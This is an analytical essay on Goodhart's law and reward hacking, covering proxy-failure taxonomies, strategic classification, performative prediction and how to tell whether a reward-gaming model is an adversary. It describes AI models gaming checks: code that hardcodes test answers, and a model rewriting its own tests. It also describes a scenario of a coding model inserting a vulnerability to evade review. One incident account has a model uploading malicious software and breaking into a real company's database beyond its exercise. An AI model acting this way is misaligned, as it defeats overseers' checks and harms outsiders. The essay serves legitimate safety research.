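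*RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for systems that detect reward hacking, sorts failures by visible behavior instead. It draws on eleven datasets and has six categories, including sycophancy, writing for style rather than substance, passing a check without solving the task, and tampering with the code that computes the reward. People can often apply these labels from a transcript, without knowing the distribution of U and V or the model's goals. To apply the deception category, however, which the benchmark defines as strategic concealment, they have to judge the model's purpose.

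### When the agent makes evaluation harder

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, distinguish two regimes by what happens to the evaluation. In the Goodhart regime, the evaluation stays the same, and the agent moves effort from qualities the evaluation does not cover to those it does. In the Campbell regime, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, the agent also spends effort on making its work harder to assess. Wang and Huang exclude changes to the evaluator's code, so a model that rewrites its own tests does not fit their definition of the Campbell regime, even though it damages the evaluation more directly than any behavior that fits.

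They adapt a model from economics in which employees neglect tasks that are hard to measure. An agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities, only some of which the evaluation covers. Let w be a quality's true weight in V, r its weight in the evaluation, and λ the degree to which the evaluation, rather than V, drives the agent's behavior. The agent then acts as if a measured quality had weight λr + (1 − λ)w and an unmeasured one weight (1 − λ)w.

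Suppose there are two qualities, each with a true weight of 1, and the evaluation gives the first its correct weight but omits the second. Let the amount of each quality be the square root of the effort spent on it. V is highest when effort is split evenly, but at λ = 0.5 the agent spends 80 percent of its effort on the measured quality, and V is 5 percent below its maximum. At λ = 0.9 the agent spends 99 percent on the measured quality, and V is 23 percent below its maximum. The evaluation measures the first quality without error, so noise causes none of this loss.

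Wang and Huang's first proposition generalizes this example. Whenever the evaluation has any influence on the agent but omits some quality, the agent puts too little effort into what it omits, and V falls short of its maximum. The proof also requires that the best plan put some effort into both measured and unmeasured qualities, a condition missing from their statement. If the best plan puts all effort into the measured qualities, the agent will do the same and lose nothing.

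They also offer an index, the weight the agent acts on divided by the true weight, to predict which qualities will get too much effort. A measured quality with an index above 1 is predicted to get more effort than it should. This prediction can fail when the evaluation overrates several qualities at once. For example, three qualities might each have a true weight of 1, while the evaluation gives them weights of 2, 10 and 0. At λ = 0.5 the first has an index of 1.5, but it gets only about 7 percent of the effort instead of a third, because nearly all the effort goes to the second.

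The second proposition is about agents that use tools. Each tool adds something to evaluate, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, 10 tools give at least 55 things to check and 100 tools give at least 5,050. A developer who can run five checks per tool covers at most 91 percent of them with 10 tools and 10 percent with 100. Wang and Huang prove that coverage falls toward zero unless evaluation effort grows as fast as the square of the number of tools. They add that the agent's behavior will become more distorted as a result. This assumes that less coverage always means more distortion, which the first proposition does not establish.

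Both propositions concern the Goodhart regime. For the Campbell regime, Wang and Huang explicitly conjecture that an agent will start to degrade the evaluation once its capability passes some threshold, and that V may then fall as capability grows further. They argue that a weak agent gains more from doing the work, while a strong one has reached diminishing returns on it and gains more from manipulation. They have not shown in general that the advantage of manipulation keeps growing with capability, which a complete proof would require.

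If the conjecture is right, the agent's objective is the same on both sides of the threshold, and only its resources change. A developer could then tell the regimes apart by asking whether the agent acts on the evaluation, but not by asking what it wants. In the Goodhart regime, the developer can respond by measuring more qualities, but in the Campbell regime a capable agent might degrade the evaluation faster than the developer can extend it. Evaluation could also get worse without the agent acting strategically, because more capable systems produce more complicated work.

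### Crossing mechanism with agency

None of these schemes directly classifies failures by both of the original questions at once. The table below does, with three columns for the other party. In the first column, only the designer pursues a goal. In the second, an agent pursues the proxy and is indifferent to V. In the third, the agent is an adversary with its own goal.

| Mechanism | No other agent | Indifferent agent | Adversary |
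|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A programmer picks the algorithm with the best test score, which is partly luck | A game-playing agent that earns rewards for new screens stays to watch flowers move at random | An applicant takes a noisy test ten times and reports only the best score |
| Extremal | A scout picks the tallest person alive, whose height comes from a disorder | A boat circles a lagoon for points | A spammer finds a message unlike anything in the filter's training data |
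| Causal | A clinic gives out painkillers and counts the drop in reported pain as recovery | A robot claw moves between the camera and an object, so that it seems to hold the object | A manager adds a zero to the sales figures |

The flower and claw examples come from Dharna and colleagues. The flowers were in the game Pokémon Red, which the designer wanted an agent to explore. Raising the threshold for what counted as a new screen solved the problem. The claw learned from people who compared video clips taken from a single angle, and the researchers fixed its problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

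In the regressional row, the two cases share a source of error but require different responses. The programmer can correct for luck by discounting the winning score. An admissions office can also discount test scores, but the best of ten attempts typically includes about 1.5 standard deviations of good luck, while a single attempt includes none on average. To choose the right discount, the office needs to know how many times the applicant took the test, which the applicant has a reason not to disclose.

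The cases in the adversary column also need more than one defense. Keeping the filter's rules secret may slow the spammer, but it would do nothing about the applicant, who doesn't need to know how the test works, or the manager, whom head office could catch by comparing the sales figures with bank deposits. An engineer who knew only a case's row or only its column would miss something in each of these cases.

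Crossing the questions also removes the overlap that Grue_Slinky complained about, since "adversarial" and "extremal" no longer compete for the same case. Every cell in the adversary column has an example, as Manheim and Garrabrant would expect. (It does not prove that every adversarial failure belongs in one of the three rows.)

The rows are still hard to apply. The agent in Pokémon Red walked to the flowers, so someone could call its failure causal. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies the three statistical labels to coding agents and has a similar difficulty. It calls the failure extremal when a demand for test coverage leads to tests that pass without checking any logic, and causal when a request to add unit tests leads to tests that pass without the work that usually makes tests a sign of good code. An engineer looking at the code might find the same useless tests in both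 cases.

The same failure can belong in different columns depending on whose side one takes. In a training method called PAIRED, one model designs tasks that should be easy for a second model and hard for a third, and it earns the difference between their scores. Dennis and colleagues wanted this to produce useful training for the third model. When they tried it on robot control, the designing model appeared to recognize the other two, and it pushed much harder against the third while making things easier for the second. It was an adversary to the model it was supposed to help train, but it was indifferent toward the researchers, because it was maximizing the score they had given it.

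### A failure with neither noise nor an adversary

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example that tests both questions. Two features of the world matter, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty. V is x + y, but only x is easy to measure, so U is x. Neither feature can be negative, and limited resources limit 2^x + 2^y to at most 20. V is highest, at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32.

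Suppose the world starts at x = 3 and y = 3, where V is 6 and some resources are unused. An optimizer that uses these resources first can raise x to 3.58 without changing y, which brings V to 6.58. After that, it can raise x only by lowering y. When x reaches 4, y has fallen to 2 and V is back to 6. In the end, x gains only another 0.25, reaching 4.25, while y falls from 2 to zero and V drops to 4.25.

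Nothing here is random, and nobody wants y to fall. The failure is not causal by Garrabrant's test, because it remains when possible worlds are sampled without intervention. In an even sample of all the feasible worlds, the average V rises to about 5.1 when x is near 3.7, then falls to 4.25 at the highest possible x. Extremal is therefore the best fit among the statistical types, and the resource limit plays the same role as the circle in Garrabrant's example.

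Krakovna and Kumar's account of side effects seems to cover this case, since U does not depend on y, just as the robot's reward does not depend on the vase. But the robot can spare the vase without losing any reward, so even a tiny penalty would stop it from breaking the vase. In Neth's example, protecting y means giving up some x. If the designer adds y to the proxy with a weight below 1/19, the optimizer still drives y to zero. The weight has to reach 1/4 before the result is as good as the starting point.

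There is clearly no opponent here, so the designer does not need secrecy or random checks. Knowing this gives the designer little help, because the same is true of the faulty till, which needs a completely different repair. The label "extremal" is more useful, because the designer can learn from it not to push x too far. But the designer most needs to know that y is missing from the proxy, and can't learn that from either label.

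Neth takes the general model from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) that full optimization of such a proxy drives every omitted feature to its minimum. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, the optimization would be incomplete, because the optimizer could still increase U by lowering that feature slightly and using the freed resources to raise a measured one. Neth suggests that this explains why correlations between a proxy and other valuable features disappear under optimization pressure.

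Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved, under a technical condition, that V will fall below any given level if some omitted feature can fall far enough. In the example, if y could drop to −10, x would rise by only another 0.07 and V would end near −5.7. Neth objects that features may not be able to fall that far. With y limited to zero, maximizing x can improve the world. If it starts at x = 2 and y = 2, V rises from 4 to 4.25. The technical condition also rules out any measure of value that has a lowest possible level, although proxies can fail under such a measure too.

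Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every best possible world has at least one omitted feature above its minimum, in which case fully optimizing the proxy cannot reach the best outcome. This condition resembles the one missing from Wang and Huang's first proposition. Actual Balance is stronger, requiring some omitted feature to be above its minimum now and any world with that feature at its minimum to be worse than the present one. Fully optimizing the proxy then leaves the world worse than doing nothing would. Both conditions hold for the start at (3, 3), but only Minimal Balance holds for the start at (2, 2). Both concern the result of full optimization, and Neth acknowledges that they do not indicate how soon the harm will come.

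Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that a designer could reach the best outcome by repeatedly changing which features the proxy includes, while holding the others constant. Neth points out that this requires measuring every feature and its effect on V, in which case the designer would hardly need a proxy. Neth prefers to stop the optimizer as soon as V starts to fall and then look for a better proxy. Starting from (3, 3), with the unused resources spent first, the optimizer would stop at a V of 6.58, very close to the maximum. The designer would only have to know whether V was rising or falling, but even this can be hard to tell when some of what matters is unmeasured or the effects are delayed. An adversary or a natural disaster might also make V fall while the optimizer was still doing good, and stopping it would then make things worse.

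## Do adversarial failures reduce to the statistical types?

An adversary can exploit a proxy U only if some options have a higher U than their value on the true goal, V, justifies. Manheim and Garrabrant accept that an adversary can work through noise, extremes or causal manipulation, which the other three types cover. If adversaries have no further method, "adversarial" describes who caused a failure, not how it happened.

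Manheim's reply to *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* rests on the claim that adversarial failures reduce to the statistical types, and Manheim argues for it in a 2019 paper. Real systems have far too many possible states for anyone to represent them all, so every agent relies on a simplified model. That model also has to cover other agents, and it often treats their behavior as noise or leaves them out. An opponent does harm by finding where the model is wrong, and Manheim lists four ways it can be wrong: regressional error, the two kinds of extremal error, and causal error. Enron, for example, could move electricity prices in its favor by choosing when power lines and plants would close for maintenance. This fits the causal type if the market's designers had assumed that maintenance schedules did not depend on the pricing rules.

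The argument works only if the list of statistical types is complete. Manheim refers to its "completeness" but doesn't prove it. Still, a gap in the list would give little reason to keep a separate adversarial type. If an adversary found an unlisted way to separate U from V, a careless designer could presumably do the same by accident, so it would be another statistical type.

The subtypes that Manheim and Garrabrant defined in 2018 also support the reduction, because each works through one of the other types. In their "normal cobra effect", the regulator rewards an agent for raising U, and the agent finds a cause of U that had never varied, so the regulator had ignored it. In the cobra story, nobody had a reason to breed cobras before the bounty, so the number of dead snakes had depended only on hunting. Manheim and Garrabrant class this as causal failure by metric manipulation.

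In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent responds to the same kind of reward by selecting cases. Suppose a hospital pays surgeons by their patients' survival rate, and a surgeon starts turning away the sickest patients. No patient's condition has changed, but the survival rate now depends more on the choice of patients and less on the surgeon's skill. This worsens regressional failure, or causes extremal failure if the selection is strong enough.

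Manheim soon thought these subtypes were incomplete and too focused on one agent facing one regulator. The post *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* adds an early version of the five multi-agent modes, but it also defines the first mode as a way of causing the earlier failures.

### The Campbell's law model

The remaining subtype takes its name from Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. (Wang and Huang's Campbell regime is a different idea.) Here the agent selects first, knowing which measure the regulator will use afterward. The regulator's proxy is U = V + X, where X is an error. The agent has a goal W and selects options with a high value of W × X. (The paper writes G_R and M_R for the regulator's goal and metric, and G_A and M_A for the agent's.)

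For example, suppose a consultant draws up a shortlist of building projects for a city. V is a project's benefit to the city, and W is how much work it would bring to the consultant's friends. V, W and X are independent and standard normal, and the consultant shortlists projects for which W × X is above 1. This alone doesn't help the friends, because W and X can be both positive or both negative, so the average W on the shortlist is zero. But the city then funds only shortlisted projects with a U of at least 2. Most of those have a positive X, and therefore a positive W, so the average W of the funded projects is about 1.25.

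The city also loses, as the average V of the funded projects falls from 1.32 to 1.01. The shortlist favors projects with an X far from zero in either direction, which raises the variance of X from 1 to about 2.3. The city would lose exactly as much if a careless clerk made errors with the same distribution, so its loss is an ordinary case of regressional failure.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that if X is normal, with any mean, the correlation between W and W × X is zero across all options and becomes positive among those the regulator selects. The first part is true only if X has a mean of zero. When W and X are independent,

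Cov(W, W × X) = E[W²]E[X] − E[W]²E[X] = E[X] × Var(W).

If X had a mean of 1 and everything else stayed the same, the correlation would be 0.71, and the consultant's shortlist would favor the friends before the city did anything. The agent in the paper's model is supposed to depend on the regulator's later choice, but it depends fully on that choice only if the mean of X is zero. The agent can fix this by subtracting the mean of X before multiplying. The second part of the claim is correct for the example, where the correlation rises to about 0.87 among projects with a U of at least 2.

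The model also poses a problem for the reduction. Suppose the city has a second score for projects, with an independent error that also has a variance of 1. On the consultant's shortlist, the second score looks much better because the shortlist has inflated only the first score's error. If a careless clerk were to blame, switching to the second score would solve the problem. But the consultant will hear about the switch and draw up the next shortlist to suit the new score, raising the variance of that score's error to 2.3 as well.

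### A cutoff that changes the scores

As a simpler example of the difficulty, suppose a college wants to admit applicants whose true score V is at least 2, where V is standard normal. At first nobody games the test, so the test score U equals V, and a cutoff of 2 admits exactly the right 2.3 percent. Then some applicants find out how to add one point to U, for instance by taking a coaching course that teaches only test tricks. The course requires some effort, so they take it only if it will get them in.

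| Who can add a point | Cutoff | Applicants admitted | Applicants wrongly admitted or rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 2.3% | 0% |
| Everyone | 2 | 15.9% | 13.6% |
| Everyone | 3 | 2.3% | 0% |
| Half | 2 | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Half | 3 | 1.2% | 1.1% |

If everyone can add the point, a cutoff of 3 restores the original group. If only half can, about 94 percent of those admitted at 3 come from that half. Everyone admitted has a true score of at least 2 and so deserves admission, but the college rejects about 94 percent of the deserving applicants in the other half. A cutoff of 3 is still the most accurate single cutoff the college can choose.

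The reduction explains the errors in each row. Someone raised U without raising V, which is causal failure. But no row would let the college predict the next. Before the gaming began, U was a perfect proxy, with no noise and no heavy tail, and the college could not have learned from those scores who could add a point.

Data from after the gaming began would mislead the college in another way. Suppose everyone can add the point, the cutoff is 2, and the college learns every applicant's V at the end of the year. Applicants with a V between 1 and 2 have taken the course, while those above 2 had no reason to, so every recorded score of 3 or more equals the applicant's V. If the college tests other cutoffs on this record, 3 looks best, though it appears to admit only 0.13 percent of applicants and reject the 2.1 percent with a V between 2 and 3. But when the college announces a cutoff of 3, only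 those rejected applicants take the course. The college then admits 17 times as many people as the record suggested, and makes no errors.

*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) defines a measure called Stackelberg regret to avoid this mistake. Like ordinary regret, it compares a learner's losses with those of the best fixed rule in hindsight, but it calculates the fixed rule's losses from how people would have responded to that rule, rather than from how they responded to the rules the learner used.

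### Strategic classification

Computer scientists study such problems as strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) presented it as a formal version of Goodhart's law. Its example is the number of books in a household, which correlates strongly with a child's success at school. If schools used this number to select students, parents could fill an attic with unread books. The paper's model has two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and Contestant, who knows the rule, can change the features that Jury sees, at a cost. Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features.

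Jury needs the distribution of features, the correct classifications and Contestant's costs to choose the best rule. The first two describe the situation before anyone responds, and the costs determine the response. If the cost of a change is the difference in price between the new features and the old, as with books, Jury can do nearly as well as possible by raising a threshold by the amount Contestant would pay to cross it. For costs in general, finding a rule close to the best is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP, even if Jury knows every person's correct classification. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) likewise describes the search for the best overall rule as intractable.

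Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough estimate of what spammers lose by changing their messages. The method beat a standard classifier even when the estimate was quite inaccurate and there was only a little gaming, so a designer may not need an exact estimate.

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives a small example of a shifted threshold. Applicants have a feature between 1 and 100 and are qualified if it is at least 50. Raising the feature by one point uses up a third of the value of acceptance, so applicants will raise it by two points but not by three. A cutoff of 52 then accepts exactly the qualified applicants, but those at 50 and 51 have to raise their feature to be accepted even though they were already qualified.

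Gaming can change what kind of rule works best, as well as where the threshold should be. Suppose half of a college's applicants are qualified, and the others can make themselves look qualified by paying half of what acceptance is worth to them. Any rule without randomness is right only half the time, because if it accepts people who look qualified, everyone will look qualified. If the college instead promises to accept everyone who looks qualified and a random half of those who don't, an unqualified applicant gains no more by paying than it costs. Nobody pays, and the college is right 75 percent of the time. Braverman and Garg point out that randomness never improves accuracy when people don't game the rule. The arrangement is also unstable, because once everyone is honest, the college could do better by breaking its promise and rejecting everyone who looks unqualified.

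They found that noise can help too. If the college sees only a noisy version of each applicant's feature, the most accurate cutoff can make fewer errors than any cutoff could without noise. In regressional failure, where options don't respond to the rule, more noise makes the result worse. A designer who assumed that adversarial failures were just combinations of the statistical types would have no reason to consider adding noise.

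Noise can also make the result fairer when gaming is harder for some people than others, as with the applicants who could not take the coaching course. For a wide range of difficulty levels in the paper's model, the most accurate single cutoff without noise classifies a minority less accurately than the majority, whether gaming is harder or easier for the minority. The right amount of noise makes accuracy equal for both groups.

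### Responses without an adversary

Data can also depend on a rule when nobody is trying to defeat the rule. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a rule with parameters θ. In the college example, θ is the cutoff, and D(2) and D(3) are different distributions of scores. The framework includes strategic classification as a special case, but it also covers cases like a bank charging a high interest rate to borrowers it considers risky. The high rate makes those borrowers more likely to default, though they would rather repay. Drivers who follow a forecast of light traffic can also cause a jam.

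These cases show that old data can be a poor guide to a new rule even without an opponent, which weakens the argument for sorting by agency. They also weaken the argument for sorting by statistics, which can't rely on one joint distribution of U and V because each rule has its own.

Defenders of the reduction can reply with a point from Perdomo and colleagues, who note that D(θ) can be read as the result of an intervention that sets the rule to θ in some causal diagram. Choosing a cutoff is then an intervention like any other, and a designer who overlooks its effect on the scores has made a causal mistake. This reply saves the reduction by enlarging the diagram. Garrabrant's causal type needs only the connections between U and V, but the new diagram must also include the designer's rule and everyone's response to it.

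Ordinary data reveal little about that part of the diagram. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), explains that the data available under one rule generally don't show how another would perform once in use. A rule can even look ideal on the data it produces when a better one exists. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. A visible feature makes heads more or less likely, and the forecast pushes the outcome further in the same direction. With moderate feedback (μ = ε = 0.2 in their notation), a forecaster who gives the feature a weight of 0.25 will see no reason to change it, because no other weight fits the resulting data better. But a weight of 0.33 would produce different data and a smaller average error.

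### One causal diagram, several responses

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) gives the best support for treating strategic behavior as a causal matter. Miller and colleagues call a person's response to a rule improvement if it raises the true outcome, and gaming if it changes the prediction without raising the true outcome. Suppose a software company favors applicants who contribute to open-source projects. This rule can lead to improvement if contributing makes people better programmers, but not if skilled programmers simply tend to contribute more.

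Designing rules that lead to improvement is provably at least as hard as discovering causes. Suppose someone has a causal diagram with the arrowheads missing, and a method that always finds a rule leading to improvement if one exists. Under a mild assumption, they could find the direction of each arrow by using the method once per line. Observational data generally can't settle these directions, so no method can reliably design such rules from that data without further causal knowledge.

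Yet one of their own examples shows that a causal diagram isn't enough. Suppose practice increases skill, skill increases open-source contributions, and the company scores applicants only on their contributions. Whether this rule invites gaming depends on how much effort practicing and contributing each take, though it seems to invite gaming because contributions are an effect of skill and not a cause. Suppose applicants respond by raising their contributions by one unit.

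- If practicing and contributing are cheaper together than separately, applicants also practice more. With a cost interaction of −0.5, their skill rises by 0.5.
- If the costs are unrelated, applicants contribute more but practice as much as before, and their skill doesn't change.
- If the two activities compete for time, applicants practice less. With a cost interaction of 0.5, their skill falls by 0.5.

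All three cases have the same diagram and the same data from before the company announced its rule. The company therefore can't predict the rule's effect without knowing what the applicants want and how hard it is for them to get it, which is information about agents even if none of them is hostile.

Later work has questioned how cleanly the causal labels apply. Most research on strategic classification assumes that changing a feature doesn't change the true outcome. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) drops this assumption, so its learning algorithm has to anticipate changes in both the feature and the outcome. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) argues that calling an observable feature causal or non-causal is sometimes meaningless, because people may change it through something nobody observes. For example, a student can raise an exam score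 by studying or by cheating, and an examiner who sees only the score can't tell whether the student has learned anything.

### Learning how people respond

The damage done under any one rule reduces to the statistical types, but the way people respond to a new rule does not. A faulty scanner that added a point to the same applicants' scores would harm the college just as much at a cutoff of 2, but like the shop's faulty till, it would not adapt when the college changed its rule. It remains open whether a designer has to understand the people who respond or can treat their response as one more relationship to measure.

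Research on performative prediction takes the second approach. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains that this research assumes data change smoothly with the rule, whereas most other models of strategic behavior specify what the agents want. Perdomo and colleagues proved that if the data respond mildly enough and the loss function is well behaved, a designer who keeps retraining on new data will settle on a stable rule without modeling anyone's motives. Retraining can fail if the response is stronger or more abrupt. For example, if the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise, the forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

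*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) extends this to strong responses. Its main example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes those with high predictions, which makes people watch them longer. Suppose a video would get one minute of viewing on its quality alone, and each minute of predicted viewing adds half a minute of actual viewing. If the platform first predicts 1 minute, people watch for 1.5, so it predicts 1.5 next time and then 1.75. The prediction rises by 0.5 and then by 0.25, and the ratio of these changes, 0.5, is the strength of the response. After two rounds of retraining, the platform can calculate that the prediction will settle at 2 minutes.

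If each predicted minute added two minutes of viewing, the predictions would go from 1 to 3 to 7 and keep growing. Hardt shows that a sufficiently large penalty on high predictions stops this growth, even if the platform doesn't know why people watch what it promotes. The predictions then settle at values proportional to each video's quality, provided the response is equally strong for all videos.

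But this calculation works only if the response stays the same. Suppose each predicted minute adds 0.5 minutes in the first round and 0.8 in the second, because video makers have learned how to benefit from promotion. The predictions then go from 1 to 1.5 to 2.2, and the ratio of the changes is 1.4, which is neither 0.5 nor 0.8. Hardt notes that the platform can no longer work out the strength of the response without further assumptions about how it changes.

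An adversary who learns from each new rule is likely to produce changes of this kind, and information about the adversary's motives and costs can then supply the missing assumptions. The college in Braverman and Garg's example could choose a cutoff of 52 without trying others first, because it knew applicants would pay for two points but not three. If a cheaper way to add points appeared, the college would have to learn the new price before choosing the next cutoff.

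## Is a model that games its reward an adversary?

A college that changes its cutoff has to consider how applicants will respond. Developers who change a reward have a similar problem, because further training will adapt the model to the new reward. Whether this makes the model an adversary depends partly on the definition of "adversary" and partly on facts about the model that are hard to establish.

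Suppose a coding model has to write a function that sorts lists. The tests check only three lists, so the model writes code that recognizes those three and returns the right answers without sorting anything. The proxy U, the share of tests passed, is at its maximum, but the model has made no progress toward the goal V, a working function.

Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft would call reward gaming an unintentional failure. They define reward hacking as unintended behavior that results from a mismatch between the stated reward and the true one. In their scheme, "unintentional" means only that nobody was attacking the model, so the term leaves open whether the model had a purpose of its own.

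Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind would call reward gaming misalignment if it caused harm, since they name a flawed reward as one source of misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines misalignment as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society, regardless of what the system knows. Its example is an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and hack them, which counts as misaligned because nobody intended such messages.

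Garrabrant's example of an adversarial failure from AI is the treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well while it is weak and turns against people once it is powerful enough. Here U is good behavior during training, V is good behavior forever, and W is whatever the system wants. The system raises U only as a means to W. The coding model may want nothing beyond passing the tests, in which case W and U are the same. A strict reading of Garrabrant's definition could exclude the model because it would have no goal separate from U, while a looser reading could include every model that earns a reward without doing the work.

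### What "knowingly" requires

Shah and colleagues call an AI system misaligned if it knowingly causes harm for any intrinsic reason that its designers would not endorse, such as a faulty reward function. Their definition is therefore not limited to adversaries, although the word "knowingly" suggests that it is.

Two of their examples show how broad this definition is. In one, developers reward an AI system for making money on the stock market and penalize it only when it gets caught trading on inside information. Training might then produce a system that honestly believes its trades are legitimate, perhaps because it forgets the fraud. In the other, an AI system knows that most people would dislike its plan for a new city, but believes they would agree "if they knew better", so it fabricates polls and hides complaints. Both systems are misaligned by this definition, although only the second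 knowingly deceives people.

A developer could look for knowledge inside a model with a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from the model's internal activations. Suppose a probe could predict, while the coding model was writing, whether the finished code would really sort lists. By Shah and colleagues' standard, the model would then "know" this. But the fact must also be a reason for the output, and a probe detects only that the information is present. The model might encode that a solution is fake, just as it encodes the solution's length, without either fact affecting what it writes. To test whether the information affects the output, the developer would have to alter it and see whether the output changed.

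A failed probe is even less conclusive. The definition covers anything the system could "in principle" predict, and a better probe might succeed, so a label can stay undecided indefinitely. Shah and colleagues describe an AI system that took a joke about putting glue on pizza as serious advice, which they call a mistake. The same answer would be misalignment if the system's activations had distinguished the joke from real advice and it had passed the joke on anyway for some reason its designers would reject.

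For reward hacking, though, a developer can apply the definition without probing the model. If training rewarded the bad output, the reason is in the reward function. Nearly all harmful reward hacking therefore counts as misalignment, whether or not the model understands what it is doing.

The broad definition fits the remedy that Shah and colleagues propose. If overseers knew everything a system knew when it produced an output, including its unconscious biases, and judged the output correctly, they would catch every case of misalignment. Shah and colleagues use a narrower term, deceptive alignment, for a system that deliberately disempowers people to achieve a long-term goal it knows they don't share. Such a system is much closer to what most people would call an adversary.

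In one of their scenarios, a coding model earns a reward for each change to the company's software that goes into use, and it learns to aim for that instead of good code. At first it only takes shortcuts that reviewers are unlikely to notice, which would look like ordinary reward hacking. Once the developers trust it and give it more permissions, it slips in a vulnerability that lets it release code without review. Shah and colleagues describe the model as now in an adversarial relationship with its overseers, but its goal has not changed since training. As of 2025, they had not observed a model acquire an unintended long-term goal in this way, and they rated the chance of it as anywhere from very unlikely to plausible.

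### Testing what a model knew

In 2026 Anthropic had to work out what its models had known during four security incidents. The models had been told they had no internet access during hacking exercises, but a configuration error had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to get into a security company's live database. Anthropic's methods would also suit cases where a model fools a grader, although none of these incidents involved that.

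In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly called the internet a simulation. Anthropic first took this at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Anthropic later withdrew that judgment, saying it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on the model's own statements.

When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time, they classified 79 percent of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly identified incoming evidence as real in only three cases, or 1 percent of its actions.

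The investigators also edited the record of the incident and reran the model from the point of the edit. In reruns from just before the model committed to uploading the package, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model said it was real from about 11 to 88 percent. But the model still acted outside the exercise in about 45 percent of runs either way. It stopped uploading the package by the original route only when a line stated outright that the host was on the public internet, and in 22 percent of those runs it looked for a simulated route instead.

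Other results suggest habit more than calculation. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when a reminder to stay within the exercise was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model kept going partly because it had already been going. But the model admitted possible harm in 27 percent of its answers when the question described the answer as a private note, compared with 13 percent otherwise, so its statements depended partly on who might read them. Anthropic also found hints of unspoken doubts in the model's internal activations, but considered that evidence weak.

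This looks like misalignment rather than a mistake by Shah and colleagues' definition, because the model had access to the relevant information. But Anthropic found no sign in any of the incidents that a model had goals beyond its assigned task or was trying to evade oversight, and the models never tried to conceal their actions. A model can therefore disregard what it can recognize without being an adversary in Garrabrant's sense.

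Another model in the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. In reruns where Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model attacked much less often. Both models harmed outsiders, and only the reruns could reveal that they responded to different information.

### Whether failures look like noise or like pursuit of a goal

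Another approach is to check whether a model's failures serve a consistent goal, regardless of what the model knows. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that people who fear misaligned AI usually assume a "supercoherent" system, which pursues one wrong goal consistently. An AI system could instead be a "hot mess" and act, as many people do, in ways that serve no consistent goal.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this contrast into a measurement. They gave models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

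Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Error-incoherence is the variance summed over all questions, divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same errors every time, and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

The models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. They answered multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, fixed real software bugs, and answered questions about AI safety. Across the tasks, error-incoherence was higher where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions also take longer, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence but was about as accurate as the shorter half.

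The effect of model size was less clear. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. Their errors were less consistent on the hardest questions, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an algorithm that steps toward the lowest point of a function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than how to reach it reliably.

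Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures may often resemble industrial accidents. In a forum post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that this conclusion relies on the ordinary meaning of "incoherent". A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost perfect, yet under the paper's measure nearly all of its tiny error counts as incoherent. RobertM also considered the results on model size mixed at best, and argued that a small model's bias in the imitation task came from a lack of ability, so it is little evidence of what goals a capable model would have.

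One of the researchers accepted some of this criticism, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for alignment, especially for superintelligence. Another critic questioned the comparison between longer and shorter attempts. On some questions, a long argument may lead to more of the available answers than a short one can, so the extra variety could come from the questions and not the models.

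RobertM complained that the paper assumes away deceptive models. A researcher replied that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that people did not want. But this holds only if the schemer acts the same way every time. For the bug-fixing task, the researchers scored each software test 1 if the model's code passed and 0 if it failed, and measured error as the squared distance from 1. If the code passes a test with probability p, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p), so variance makes up a fraction p of the error.

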